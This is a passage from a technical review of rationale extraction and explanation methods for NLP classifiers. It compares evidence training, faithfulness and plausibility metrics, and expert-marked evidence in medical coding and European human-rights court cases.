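| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 0.12 | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| | BERT-Mini | 0.26 | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
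| | TF-IDF | 0.09 | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | 0.64 | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| | BERT-Mini | 0.19 | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| | TF-IDF | 0.42 | +0.24 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

On HateXplain, all three classifiers lost accuracy. DistilBERT, which started at 84.8%, lost about 0.7 points of accuracy for each point of AUPRC gained, and the TF-IDF model lost about 1.3. The chosen TF-IDF model was trained with 99.8% of the weight on the evidence loss, so training put little weight on predicting labels correctly.

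DistilBERT's average gain of 1.1 points was uneven across posts. About half already had a perfect AUPRC of 1 and could not improve. They lost less than one point on average, while the rest gained 3.3. Because of this ceiling, small random changes to the word scores would also produce some of that contrast, but they wouldn't be expected to raise the overall average.

On the tweets, all three chosen models improved slightly on both scores. The reported changes are consistent with a test set of 3,266 tweets, a fifth of the collection, in which DistilBERT's gain of 0.09 points would be three tweets. By the same reasoning, the film review test set had 360 reviews, and a change of 0.28 points is a single review. Resck and colleagues also picked the models by their test results, and the best-scoring of 30 models will often beat the original by a few texts through luck. In other settings, such as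 DistilBERT with five random fragments, the chosen tweet model lost 0.12 points of accuracy.

The film reviews don't provide much evidence about plausibility either. Judging by the relative changes the paper reports, AUPRC after training was between 0.11 and 0.13 for all three classifiers. People marked about 8% of the words, so a random ranking would score about 0.09.

The measured gain in plausibility for a given loss of accuracy also depends on the explanation method. With BERT-Large, a bigger model, the researchers chose the same HateXplain classifier whether they explained it with LIME or SHAP. Its accuracy fell by 0.73 points, while its AUPRC rose by 2.5 points when measured with LIME and 8.8 with SHAP.

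### What happened to faithfulness

For the two language models on HateXplain, sufficiency improved by 0.25 and 0.40, while comprehensiveness fell by no more than 0.05. Resck and colleagues conclude that the method preserves faithfulness. For TF-IDF on the same data, sufficiency improved by 0.13 and comprehensiveness fell by 0.10, so the two changes nearly cancel out.

Sufficiency may also have improved simply because the evidence loss trains the last layer on fragments, the kind of input that the sufficiency test uses. Hase and colleagues found that training on texts with missing words changes faithfulness scores considerably, so an improvement here needn't mean that LIME describes the classifier any better.

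Resck and colleagues also compared their method with attention training, using BERT and all three HateXplain classes. They again chose one model for each method by judgement:

| Training | Accuracy | AUPRC | Sufficiency (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention loss | 67.5% | 0.720 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Evidence loss | 66.5% | 0.730 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The evidence loss scores one point higher than attention training on AUPRC and one point lower on accuracy. The largest difference is in comprehensiveness, where attention training is clearly better. A reader who cares most about whether the highlighted words mattered to the prediction would probably choose attention training, although it requires a model with attention weights.

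### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

Resck and colleagues argue that, for a fixed model design, bringing a model closer to the human-marked evidence must raise the label loss, because it moves the model away from the weights that ordinary training finds to minimise that loss. In all but one of their experiments, no single model was best on both accuracy and AUPRC.

The first part is correct for the loss on the training data, at least where one set of weights is best. Accuracy on new texts need not fall, however, because a model that minimises its training loss may have fitted accidents of the training data, and training on the marked evidence can steer it away from them. The researchers found signs of this when they tested their HateXplain-trained DistilBERT models on HatEval, a collection of tweets about specific groups. The chosen model lost 0.8 points of accuracy on HateXplain but gained 0.47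 on HatEval. Another model on the frontier lost 3.64 points on HateXplain and gained 1.32 on HatEval.

The second part is weaker evidence of a conflict between accuracy and AUPRC than it seems. If the two scores were completely unrelated across 30 models, the chance of the same model coming first on both would be 1 in 30, so we would expect several models on the frontier even without a conflict. It is more relevant to compare the chosen models with the original classifier, and on the tweets they were slightly better than it on both scores.

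A conflict measured in the last layer may also result partly from freezing the rest of the network, because the last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes. If one of those features mixes "enchanting" with some unmarked word, the layer can't increase the influence of one without the other. Training the whole network could separate them.

Whether accuracy must conflict with human agreement depends mostly on which words are informative. AUPRC only requires marked words to rank above unmarked ones. A classifier could give "enchanting" a weight of 2.0, "romance" 1.0, "was" 0.5 and the unmarked "throughout" 0.3, and still get a perfect score on the ten-word review. But if "throughout" is the best predictor in the data and should have a weight of 3.0, the classifier has to underuse it to agree with people. Annotators sometimes mark filler words like "was" as part of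 a phrase, so some conflict of this kind is likely in most datasets, but it may be too small to notice.

### Experiments in which both scores rose

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) looked for ways to make human-marked evidence more useful to a classifier. When they gave an ordinary BERT only the marked words from MultiRC instead of the full text, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. This advantage disappeared once they removed about 40% of the marked words, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Omitting a relevant word evidently hurts accuracy more than including an irrelevant one, but the usual training penalises both mistakes equally.

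On this basis they changed the selector-predictor design in four ways:

- They penalised missed evidence more heavily than extra words.
- They selected whole sentences where people had marked whole sentences.
- They let the predictor read the full text, with a tag on each word showing whether the selector had picked it.
- They ignored marked evidence from which the predictor couldn't get the right label.

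The table compares the best combination of these changes with simpler models.

| Dataset | Model | Label accuracy | Evidence F1 | Evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | BERT on the full text | 68.1% | – | – |
| | Selector, labels only | 67.2% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| | Selector, with marked evidence | 67.0% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| | Best combination | 71.2% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| FEVER | BERT on the full text | 90.2% | – | – |
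| | Selector, labels only | 88.3% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| | Selector, with marked evidence | 90.7% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| | Best combination | 91.5% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| e-SNLI | BERT on the full text | 89.7% | – | – |
| | Selector, labels only | 88.9% | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| | Selector, with marked evidence | 87.8% | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| | Best combination | 90.1% | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Simply adding marked evidence to the selector's training lowered accuracy slightly on MultiRC and by about a point on e-SNLI. The best combination was more accurate and selected better evidence than every simpler model on all three datasets. Its gains over BERT on the full text were statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI. It was the best of 72 models on MultiRC and FEVER and of 36 on e-SNLI, so its gains are probably somewhat overstated, but luck is unlikely to explain all of the three-point gain on MultiRC.

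The fourth change, ignoring unhelpful evidence, didn't help and is absent from all three winning models. All three include the tags, which remove the word limit that makes selector-predictor models somewhat less accurate. But if the predictor can read everything, nothing guarantees that it relied on the tagged words, a drawback Carton and colleagues acknowledge. While accuracy and plausibility both rose, one trade-off was losing the assurance of faithfulness that comes from hiding the other words.

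The gains were largest on MultiRC, as they had expected from testing the classifier on marked evidence alone, and the sizes of the other gains also matched expectations. Three datasets are too few to show whether sufficiency and improvement are linked, and Kamp and colleagues found no link on their 14 tasks.

Atanasova's thesis work on diagnostics-guided training also reports gains in both label scores and agreement with human evidence, on three reasoning tasks. While the model learns to select sentences as evidence, the training directly rewards it for some of the properties from the 2020 comparison, including faithfulness and similar explanations for similar texts.

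Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, claim better accuracy as well, but their figures show a small cost. REFER trains a selector and a predictor together, and uses an approximation to pass the prediction error back through the choice of words. These are its results on e-SNLI, with the usual direction for sufficiency:

| | Without evidence training | With evidence training |
|---|---|---|
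| Label accuracy | 90.47% | 90.33% |
| AUPRC | 0.211 | 0.869 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.059 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.243 | 0.329 |

The loss of 0.14 points is about 14 pairs in a test set of 9,807, which is very small for such a large improvement in the evidence. Accuracy also fell by 0.3 to 1.1 points on four other test sets that the model hadn't trained on. It rose only on a set of 50 pairs that the researchers annotated themselves, where the two-point gain is a single pair. Explanations were worse when the model was wrong. The sufficiency score was 0.157 for wrong predictions and 0.049 for right ones, so the model relied less on its human-like evidence in the cases where a user would most want to know what had happened.

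### Do the gains come from the human evidence?

A model can improve during evidence training even if it learns nothing from the evidence. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a comparison that earlier studies had left out. They trained models to attend to human-marked words, as Mathew and colleagues had done, and separately trained models to attend to the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding marked ones where possible. They ran the comparison on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection (judging whether a text is for or against something).

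The random words often helped as much as the human-marked ones. The gains were largest with very little training data, such as 100 texts. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the attention loss adds noise, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training texts. They checked this by shuffling the labels, so that the model could learn them only by memorising individual texts. Without the attention loss, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa, a related model, after about 70. Adding the attention loss slowed the overfitting.

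They also explained the trained models with SHAP. The attention had moved towards the marked words, but the SHAP scores didn't reflect the change. Attention training may therefore make attention maps look more human without much changing how the model makes its predictions.

Human marking did matter in one experiment, in which the researchers changed the punctuation in up to 75% of 500 film reviews so that positive reviews used exclamation marks and negative ones question marks. A model can learn to rely on the punctuation instead of the words, and it will then fail when the marks are swapped. Training on human-marked words reduced this dependence more than training on random words, at least when the false clue was strong. Human evidence seems most useful when the data contain a shortcut that people wouldn't take. In that case, training on it is also likely to lower accuracy on ordinary test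 data and raise accuracy on other data.

### Combined scores that hide a loss

Researchers have at least three goals to balance and are tempted to reduce them to one number. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) propose such a number in *UNIREX*, along with a training method. The method adds separately weighted losses for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and agreement with people to the label loss. A second network, the highlighter, learns to score the words.

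Their combined score, the normalised relative gain, places each system between the worst and the best in the comparison:

rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

For sufficiency, the formula is reversed because lower is better. The rescaled scores are averaged within each goal, and then the three goals are averaged. Two systems trained with human-marked evidence on the film reviews, FRESH and saliency-guided training (SGT), get almost the same result. The FRESH predictor sees only the extracted words, while the SGT classifier reads the whole review and learns to rely on the words that an attribution method ranks highest.

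| Goal | FRESH: raw score | Rescaled | SGT: raw score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label macro-F1 over classes | 0.748 | 0.070 | 0.957 | 0.971 |
| Plausibility (AUPRC shown) | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.183 |
| Faithfulness (comprehensiveness shown) | 0.193 | 0.691 | 0.152 | 0.604 |
| Combined | | 0.587 | | 0.586 |

The rescaled figures for plausibility and faithfulness also include word F1 and sufficiency. FRESH and SGT have equal combined scores, but nobody choosing between them would consider them equivalent. FRESH mislabels about a quarter of the reviews and SGT about one in 23, while SGT's evidence hardly agrees with what people marked.

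The combined score also depends on which systems are compared. A third system, A2R, has the worst label score on the film reviews, 0.732. Without A2R, FRESH would have the worst, and its rescaled label score would drop from 0.070 to 0. FRESH's combined score would then be 0.564 and SGT's 0.585, so removing A2R, which beats neither of them, would put SGT ahead of FRESH. On CoS-E, where guessing among five answers gives 20% accuracy, FRESH with human-marked evidence answers 20.4% of questions correctly and still gets a combined score of 0.504. An ordinary classifier that answers 63.6% correctly and is explained by integrated gradients, an attribution method, gets 0.578.

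The unaveraged results are more useful. The next table gives them for three systems from Chan and colleagues: an ordinary classifier explained by integrated gradients, a separate highlighter trained only on human marking, and the same highlighter with the faithfulness losses added.

| Dataset | Explanation | Label macro-F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
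| Film reviews | Integrated gradients | 0.953 | 0.089 | 0.134 | 0.219 |
| | Highlighter | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.024 | 0.238 |
| | Highlighter + faithfulness | 0.943 | 0.937 | 0.283 | 0.216 |
| MultiRC | Integrated gradients | 0.698 | 0.187 | 0.162 | 0.222 |
| | Highlighter | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.127 | 0.322 |
| | Highlighter + faithfulness | 0.675 | 0.719 | 0.135 | 0.165 |
| e-SNLI | Integrated gradients | 0.908 | 0.478 | 0.308 | 0.414 |
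| | Highlighter | 0.908 | 0.879 | 0.311 | 0.371 |
| | Highlighter + faithfulness | 0.905 | 0.870 | 0.335 | 0.346 |

A separate highlighter greatly raises plausibility without reducing accuracy, because it does not change the classifier. The small differences in label scores between the first two rows for each dataset are variation between training runs. On the film reviews, removing the highlighted words lowers the classifier's confidence by only 0.024, so the highlights show what a person would mark but little about the prediction. The faithfulness losses make the classifier rely more on the highlighted words, but they also lower label scores by 1.5 points on the film reviews, 2.4 on MultiRC and 0.3 on e-SNLI, compared with the highlighter alone.

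The AUPRC on the film reviews is suspiciously high. The highlighter's word F1 there is 0.895, while people in ERASER's agreement study reached only 0.799, so the two papers probably scored this dataset differently. The pattern on the other two datasets doesn't depend on the film-review results.

Highlighters also need few marked examples to produce plausible highlights, whether or not those highlights reflect how the model makes its predictions. On SST, marked evidence for 0.5% of the training texts (35 of 6,920) gave an AUPRC of about 0.75, compared with 0.86 for the full set.

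### Should anyone train for plausibility?

According to Resck and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds that an explanation method designed to be plausible is designed to convince users of the model's decision, and may do so with reasons the model never used.

Resck and colleagues reply that they never train the explanation method. LIME and SHAP work exactly as before, and neither appears in the loss. Instead, the classifier learns to base its decisions on the words that people consider relevant. If the explanations then look more human, it is because the classifier's decisions have become more human. Resck and colleagues also cite another paper's view that, between two equally correct explanation methods, the one that agrees better with people may be preferable.

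This is a good answer for their own design, but it doesn't cover every method called evidence training. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies directly to a separate highlighter trained on human marking. It also applies to attention training if someone presents the attention weights as the explanation, since Herrewijnen and colleagues found that these weights can change without a matching change in SHAP scores.

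A small user study by Chan and colleagues shows how such explanations mislead. Five people saw 50 film review snippets from SST with the words each system had highlighted, and guessed which label the system had predicted. A2R, trained with human-marked evidence, had an AUPRC of 0.86, among the highest in the comparison, but people guessed its prediction correctly only 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. They took the highlights as support for the obvious label, but the system had often predicted the other one. For "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", for example, A2R highlighted much the same words as a person would but predicted "positive".

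Resck and colleagues' reply assumes that the attribution method is perfectly faithful, as they state in a footnote. If LIME misses part of what the classifier does, training could improve the part that LIME shows and leave a shortcut in the part it doesn't. Readers could then no longer detect the shortcut from the highlights. The more direct check is to test the trained classifier on data where the suspected shortcut fails, as Herrewijnen and colleagues did by swapping the punctuation.

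## Medical records and court judgments, where experts mark the evidence

Judging a diagnosis code or a human-rights ruling, or the evidence for either, takes professional training, whereas anyone who can read a film review can say whether it is positive and which words show it. Expert marking is expensive, so these datasets are small and often have only one or two experts per text. One expert's habits can therefore shape the whole reference that researchers use to score a system.

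### Diagnosis codes and their evidence

After a hospital stay, a professional coder reads the patient's notes and assigns codes from a standard list, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The code I10, for example, means primary hypertension (high blood pressure). Hospitals use the codes for statistics and billing. The notes can run to thousands of words, and there are more than 140,000 possible codes. Most patients receive several codes, so a system that suggests them has to find separate evidence for each one. A coder reviewing a suggestion can then go straight to the relevant passage.

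Early studies had people rate the extracted evidence. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, compared systems by how many of their snippets a physician rated "informative" or "highly informative". Kim and Deng (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, report that their system predicted codes more accurately than human coders but still required a professional coder's expertise to use, because its explanations weren't good enough. The comparison may be unfair to the human coders, who worked in a "primitive" web interface, according to the companion paper, *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022).

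Ratings have to be collected again for every new system, whereas marked evidence can be reused. MDACE, a dataset of 302 hospital admissions, provides such evidence for medical coding. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) describes how two teams of professional coders marked it. One team marked only enough evidence to justify each code, an average of 11.3 passages per document. The other marked all the evidence it found, an average of 31.4. The passages are about two words each, in documents of around 2,000 words.

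Some codes are much easier to find evidence for than others. Coders marked evidence for hypertension (code I10) 133 times, but it included only eight different expressions, such as "hypertension" and "HTN". For a history of nicotine dependence, the 20 marked passages included 19 different expressions. One was "in the distant past", which supports the code only when read with the unmarked words about smoking.

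### Plausible evidence without marked training data

The best earlier method trained a model's attention on passages that coders had marked. This is expensive because each coding system, and each new version of it, needs its own marked passages. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, tried to get equally good evidence without marked passages by changing both the classifier and the attribution method.

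They trained the classifier to rely less on irrelevant words, in three alternative ways:

- Input gradient regularisation adds a penalty when small changes to the words' numerical representations would change the loss a lot.
- Projected gradient descent searches for small changes to those representations that raise the loss as much as possible, then trains the model to predict the right codes despite them.
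- Token masking finds a small set of words that nearly preserves the model's output, masks the other 90% or so, and trains the model to give the same output with and without the masked words.

The new attribution method, AttInGrad, multiplies each word's attention weight by its gradient × input score. Edin and colleagues had noticed that attention and gradient × input often made mistakes on different words. Suppose attention gives "hypertension" 0.30 and a full stop 0.45, while gradient × input gives them 0.50 and 0.05. Attention alone ranks the full stop first. The products are 0.15 and 0.02, so AttInGrad ranks "hypertension" first.

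Edin and colleagues report that a robust model combined with AttInGrad produced evidence at least as plausible and faithful as the supervised method's. Beckh and colleagues point out that the approach still used the coders' marked evidence to set the cutoff for which words to highlight. Setting one cutoff takes far fewer examples than training a model, but a hospital with no marked evidence would have to choose the cutoff some other way.

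### How close the evidence comes

A coder can learn little from overlap F1 about whether the highlighting leads to the right place in a long document, so Beckh and colleagues sort the results into five categories. In the examples below, a coder has marked "hypertension" near the start of a note that mentions it again at the end.

| Category | Rule | Example of model evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same words as the coder marked | The first "hypertension" |
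| Proximate | Some overlap with every marked passage, and any extra words within 10 tokens | "severe hypertension" near the start |
| Partial | Some overlap, but a marked passage is missed or an extra word is further away | Both mentions of "hypertension" |
| No match | No overlap | Only the second mention |
| Empty | No word scores above the cutoff | Nothing |

They compared a supervised model, trained on marked evidence, with an unsupervised one, trained by input gradient regularisation, on 586 pieces of evidence from 61 discharge summaries. The supervised model found at least one marked word in roughly 80% of cases, and it had more exact matches and fewer cases with no match than the unsupervised model. But it was no better at predicting codes, getting 374 of the 586 cases right, compared with 379 for the unsupervised model. As with several of the models in the previous section, training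 on marked evidence improved the selection of evidence and left label accuracy about the same.

Many of the failures may not be real. Two of the researchers read the evidence in the "no match" category and judged that about half of it meant the same as the coder's evidence (46% for the supervised model and 53% for the other). They compared only the extracted words, without the context, so "hypertension" in a sentence about the patient's father would have counted as a match. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) notes that MDACE also allows matching that ignores position. This gives credit for a second mention of the same diagnosis, but it also ignores context.

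Edin and colleagues suggest that coders may have marked only the first mention of a condition. Beckh and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found that the marks of the team marking sufficient evidence were not concentrated at the beginning of documents. The unmarked mentions could therefore be anywhere, and scoring only first mentions wouldn't solve the problem.

Other mismatches are more informative about the model. The highlighted evidence for shingles included "acyclovir", a drug that treats it, and the evidence for depression included "anxiety". A coder can't assign a diagnosis just because the patient received a drug that has several uses. But if the model relied on the drug name, highlighting it is faithful, and the coder can see that the suggestion may rest on a correlation.

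### Short evidence and missed codes

Beckh and colleagues also grouped the evidence from all 50 available models by length. When a model extracted very few words for a code, the code was more likely to be wrong. The length of the coders' own evidence made little difference, so the link isn't simply due to conditions that are hard to recognise from a few words.

They find this surprising, since one might expect a good explanation to be short. One possible reason is that models tend to highlight every mention of a condition, and a condition that the notes mention four times is easier to recognise and gives the model more text to highlight. The cutoff may also contribute. When a model gives a code almost no probability, small changes to the text may hardly affect its output, so few words have gradient scores above the cutoff. In the cases where the supervised model highlighted nothing, the average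 probability of the code was 0.002.

This finding concerns recall, the share of correct codes that the model predicted. More than a third of the cases were codes that the model had failed to predict, and a coder using the system would never see evidence for those. The test excluded wrongly suggested codes because nobody had marked evidence for them. A coder therefore can't conclude that a suggested code with one highlighted word is probably wrong. To test that, researchers would have to group the suggested codes by evidence length and compare the precision of the groups.

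### Too much evidence or too little

The balance between extracting too much and too little is easier to see in *EPPCMINERBEN* (Fodeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 752 secure messages between patients and staff at Yale New Haven Hospital. Annotators labelled each sentence by what it does, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and marked the phrase that supported the label. The researchers then gave 13 language models the same task.

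QwQ-32, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had an evidence precision of 0.796 and a recall of 0.551. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had a precision of 0.270 and a recall of 0.861. Their F1 scores are:

QwQ-32: 2 × 0.796 × 0.551 / (0.796 + 0.551) = 0.651

Llama-3.1-8B: 2 × 0.270 × 0.861 / (0.270 + 0.861) = 0.412

The models make opposite errors, and F1 separates them here because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. However, QwQ-32 and the larger Llama-3.3-70B have similar F1 scores when the prompt includes one example. The last two columns show what the scores would mean for 100 marked phrases.

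| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Phrases missed | Wrong phrases returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32 | 0.781 | 0.554 | 0.648 | 45 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.669 | 15 | 70 |

A nurse looking for messages that need an urgent reply would probably prefer the Llama model, because deleting a wrong phrase is easier than noticing a missing one. A researcher counting how often doctors encourage questions might prefer QwQ-32.

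The low precision of the Llama models probably comes mostly from separate phrases that match no marked evidence. Fodeh and colleagues attribute it to copying too much surrounding text, but their scoring rule allows for a lot of extra text. It counts a phrase as correct if the phrase lies within the marked phrase or contains it, or if the two share at least 60% of their combined words. A model that returned the whole sentence every time would therefore score perfectly wherever the sentence had marked evidence.

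The rule also doesn't require the phrase to support the right label, so this evidence score, unlike the FEVER score, can be high for a system whose labels are mostly wrong. Llama-3.1-70B had the best evidence F1, 0.828, but its F1 for the detailed labels was only 0.442 with the same prompt. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B had a label F1 of zero, apparently because it didn't follow the required format, but it found 86% of the marked phrases.

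### Predicting rulings on human rights

A court must justify its decision, so evidence in law has to do more than point to the right passage. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) tested whether extracted evidence would satisfy lawyers. The task is to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) found a violation.

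The labels in a widely used dataset from 2019 first had to be corrected. Its training set listed 3,549 cases as having no violation, but the court had ruled that way in only 652 of them. It had declared most of the others inadmissible without deciding whether a violation had occurred, so no evidence in those cases could support the label. The new dataset has 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The experiments used all the cases without a violation and an equal number with one. The classifier, a version of BERT trained on legal texts, reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 over the classes.

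The researchers compared two ways of extracting evidence from this classifier. MaRC gives every word a value between 0 (masked) and 1 (kept), and adjusts the values to minimise:

−*L*(kept words) + *L*(remaining words) + length penalty + scatter penalty

Here *L* is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label. To keep the selected words together, the method spreads some of each word's weight to its neighbours. A word at distance *d* receives a share of exp(−*d*²/σ), where σ is also learned. With σ at 2, the next word receives 61% and a word three places away receives 1%. With σ at 8, the word three places away receives 32%. The scatter penalty favours larger values of σ.

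ISR applies seven scoring methods, including LIME, attention and random scores, and extracts passages of different lengths with each. For each case, it keeps the passage whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

Namazov and colleagues measured faithfulness with Carton and colleagues' corrected sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using a fully masked text as the baseline. Higher is better for both:

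| Evidence | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Label F1 with only the evidence | Label F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC leads on both faithfulness scores, but it optimises almost exactly what they measure. ISR selects for something close to comprehensiveness and comes second on that score, but its sufficiency is hardly better than that of random words. Attention has low sufficiency, yet the classifier does nearly as well with only the words attention selects as with the full text. This is possible because a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 lowers sufficiency without changing the label.

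Removing random passages (the random row) lowers the classifier's F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, close to guessing, which suggests that it performs poorly on masked text. When the researchers retrained the classifier after each removal, as in ROAR, ISR did better than MaRC and attention did best. The automatic tests therefore give different results for which method is more faithful.

### The experts' verdicts

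The expert study covered ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A read the facts of each case, knowing which right the state had violated, and marked the supporting evidence. Expert B then saw only the text extracted by Expert A, MaRC or ISR, and judged whether it supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that a violation had occurred.

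ISR's evidence failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Much of it was unreadable. In a Russian case about an eviction, ISR returned 25 fragments, including "gift b. annulment" and "on appeal. 15. on 13". Expert A had marked whole paragraphs or long passages that kept the events in order. Expert B found these far more sufficient, although they contained fewer tokens than MaRC's evidence (3,959 against 5,183).

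Namazov and colleagues conclude that the models' reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, despite strong faithfulness scores. This is plausible for MaRC, but ISR's low sufficiency means that the fragments it selected may not have been the model's reasons. The classifier may also have wrongly predicted "no violation" in some of the ten cases, and Expert B would then be right to reject the evidence for that label. The difference between seven and nine failures is too small to rank the methods.

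Some of the failures also come from the choice of unit. Chalkidis and colleagues (2021), whose instructions Expert A followed, had extracted whole paragraphs from the same court's cases. According to Namazov and colleagues, Chalkidis's team scored these paragraphs against 50 cases with expert-marked "gold" evidence and additional, lower-grade "silver" evidence. Suppose an expert marks a 60-word paragraph and a system extracts six words from the middle. Word precision is 1 and word recall is 0.10. If the system had to return the whole paragraph, both would be 1, and a lawyer could read the result. Extracting paragraphs avoids broken sentences but can't show which part of a paragraph mattered to the model. The original overlap score also doesn't measure whether the marked paragraphs together are enough to decide the case, which Expert B had to judge.

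### Language models in place of the expert

The expert study cost thousands of euros for ten cases, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace Expert B. Three models judged the same 30 sets of evidence, with and without examples of Expert B's verdicts on other cases. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each model and Expert B.

| Model | Sufficient? Without examples | With examples | Supportive? Without examples | With examples |
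|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

Even the best result, 0.40, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study provides little evidence about what current models could do.

The lower scores for support may be partly due to a difference in the instructions. Expert B decided whether the evidence supported a violation of the article. The models had to decide whether it supported the claim that the article applies to the case. The article on private and family life can apply to an eviction that the court finds lawful, so a model could answer correctly and still disagree with Expert B.

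Language models need to be checked against an expert even when they agree with each other. When the examples included a polished version of Expert B's comments, Mixtral and Gemma agreed with each other on sufficiency with a kappa of 0.87, but their kappas with Expert B were 0.19 and 0.21. A researcher who had only the models' verdicts might have concluded from the 0.87 that they were reliable.

### Expert disagreement as a ceiling

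A plausibility score compares a system's output with the evidence one expert marked, but another expert would have marked different evidence. Suppose two experts each mark four phrases and agree on two, giving an F1 of 0.50 between them. The table shows how three possible outputs score against each expert.

| System output | F1 against expert 1 | F1 against expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's four phrases | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
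| Only the two shared phrases | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All six phrases | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

No output can average more than 0.80 across the experts, so a system that scores 0.72 has reached 90% of what is possible. Averaging also rewards systems that return everything any expert marked. A system can still score 1 against a single expert, but only by copying that expert's personal choices. If a system scores above the agreement between experts, it is therefore worth checking whether it has learned one annotator's habits.

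In MDACE, the ceiling depends heavily on the instructions. One team marked all the evidence, averaging 31.4 passages per document, and the other marked only sufficient evidence, averaging 11.3. Even if the first team's evidence had included all of the second's, the F1 between them would be only about 0.53. The actual overlap was smaller. On the 118 notes that both teams coded, Beckh and colleagues counted 1,602 unique codes, of which only 331 were identical. The sufficient evidence was a subset of the complete evidence for just 55 of those 331. If they counted only strict subsets, the 55 excludes codes for which both teams marked the same words. The teams also followed different coding rules, so some of the disagreement is about billing rather than the patient.

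Before the main legal study, four experts judged individual fragments from five cases per method. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa but suitable for more than two people), was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. Alpha is lower for ISR mainly because positive verdicts were rarer. The experts found only 13 of MaRC's 159 fragments supportive and 8 of ISR's 170, and chance agreement is very high when nearly every verdict is negative. These figures imply that any two experts gave the same verdict on about 96% of fragments for both methods.

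In the main study, a single expert gave all the verdicts, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed. Fodeh and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.74 (kappa), close to the figures for crowd workers in ERASER. They settled the remaining differences with an adjudicator and in meetings, which produced a clean reference that doesn't show which phrases were disputed.

### When experts differ from each other and from the machine

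Each expert's markings are worth keeping separately, because researchers can then score the experts against one another on the same texts and with the same metric as the system. Reporting both scores shows readers how close the system comes to the upper limit set by expert agreement. Sorting the disagreements by cause also helps. If two coders assigned different codes, comparing their evidence makes no sense, and the case belongs with the label errors. If one marked the first mention of a condition and the other marked every mention, the instructions need changing.

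When both experts' markings are reasonable, one option is to calculate recall only on what both marked and precision on what either marked. In the example with six phrases, all three outputs in the table would score 1 on both measures, while a system that returned one phrase both experts marked and one neither marked would score 0.50 on both. The rule becomes more lenient as experts are added, because together they mark more text but agree on less of it. It also fails when two experts build equally good arguments from different facts. In that case, it is better to treat each expert's marking as a complete alternative, as SciFact does with its evidence sets, and compare the system's output with the closest one.

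When the machine extracts evidence that no expert marked, another expert can read it in context, without knowing its source, and decide whether it supports the label. If it does, the reference was incomplete. If it doesn't, a removal test on a model trained to handle missing words can help to show whether the fault is in the model or in the highlighting. Suppose a coding system highlights "acyclovir" for shingles and the expert rejects it. If masking the word lowers the probability of the code, the model relied on the drug name and needs correcting. If the probability stays the same, the highlighting may be wrong, or other words in the notes may support the code just as well. Masking those words together with the drug name would help to tell which.

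## Language models that quote evidence for their own answers

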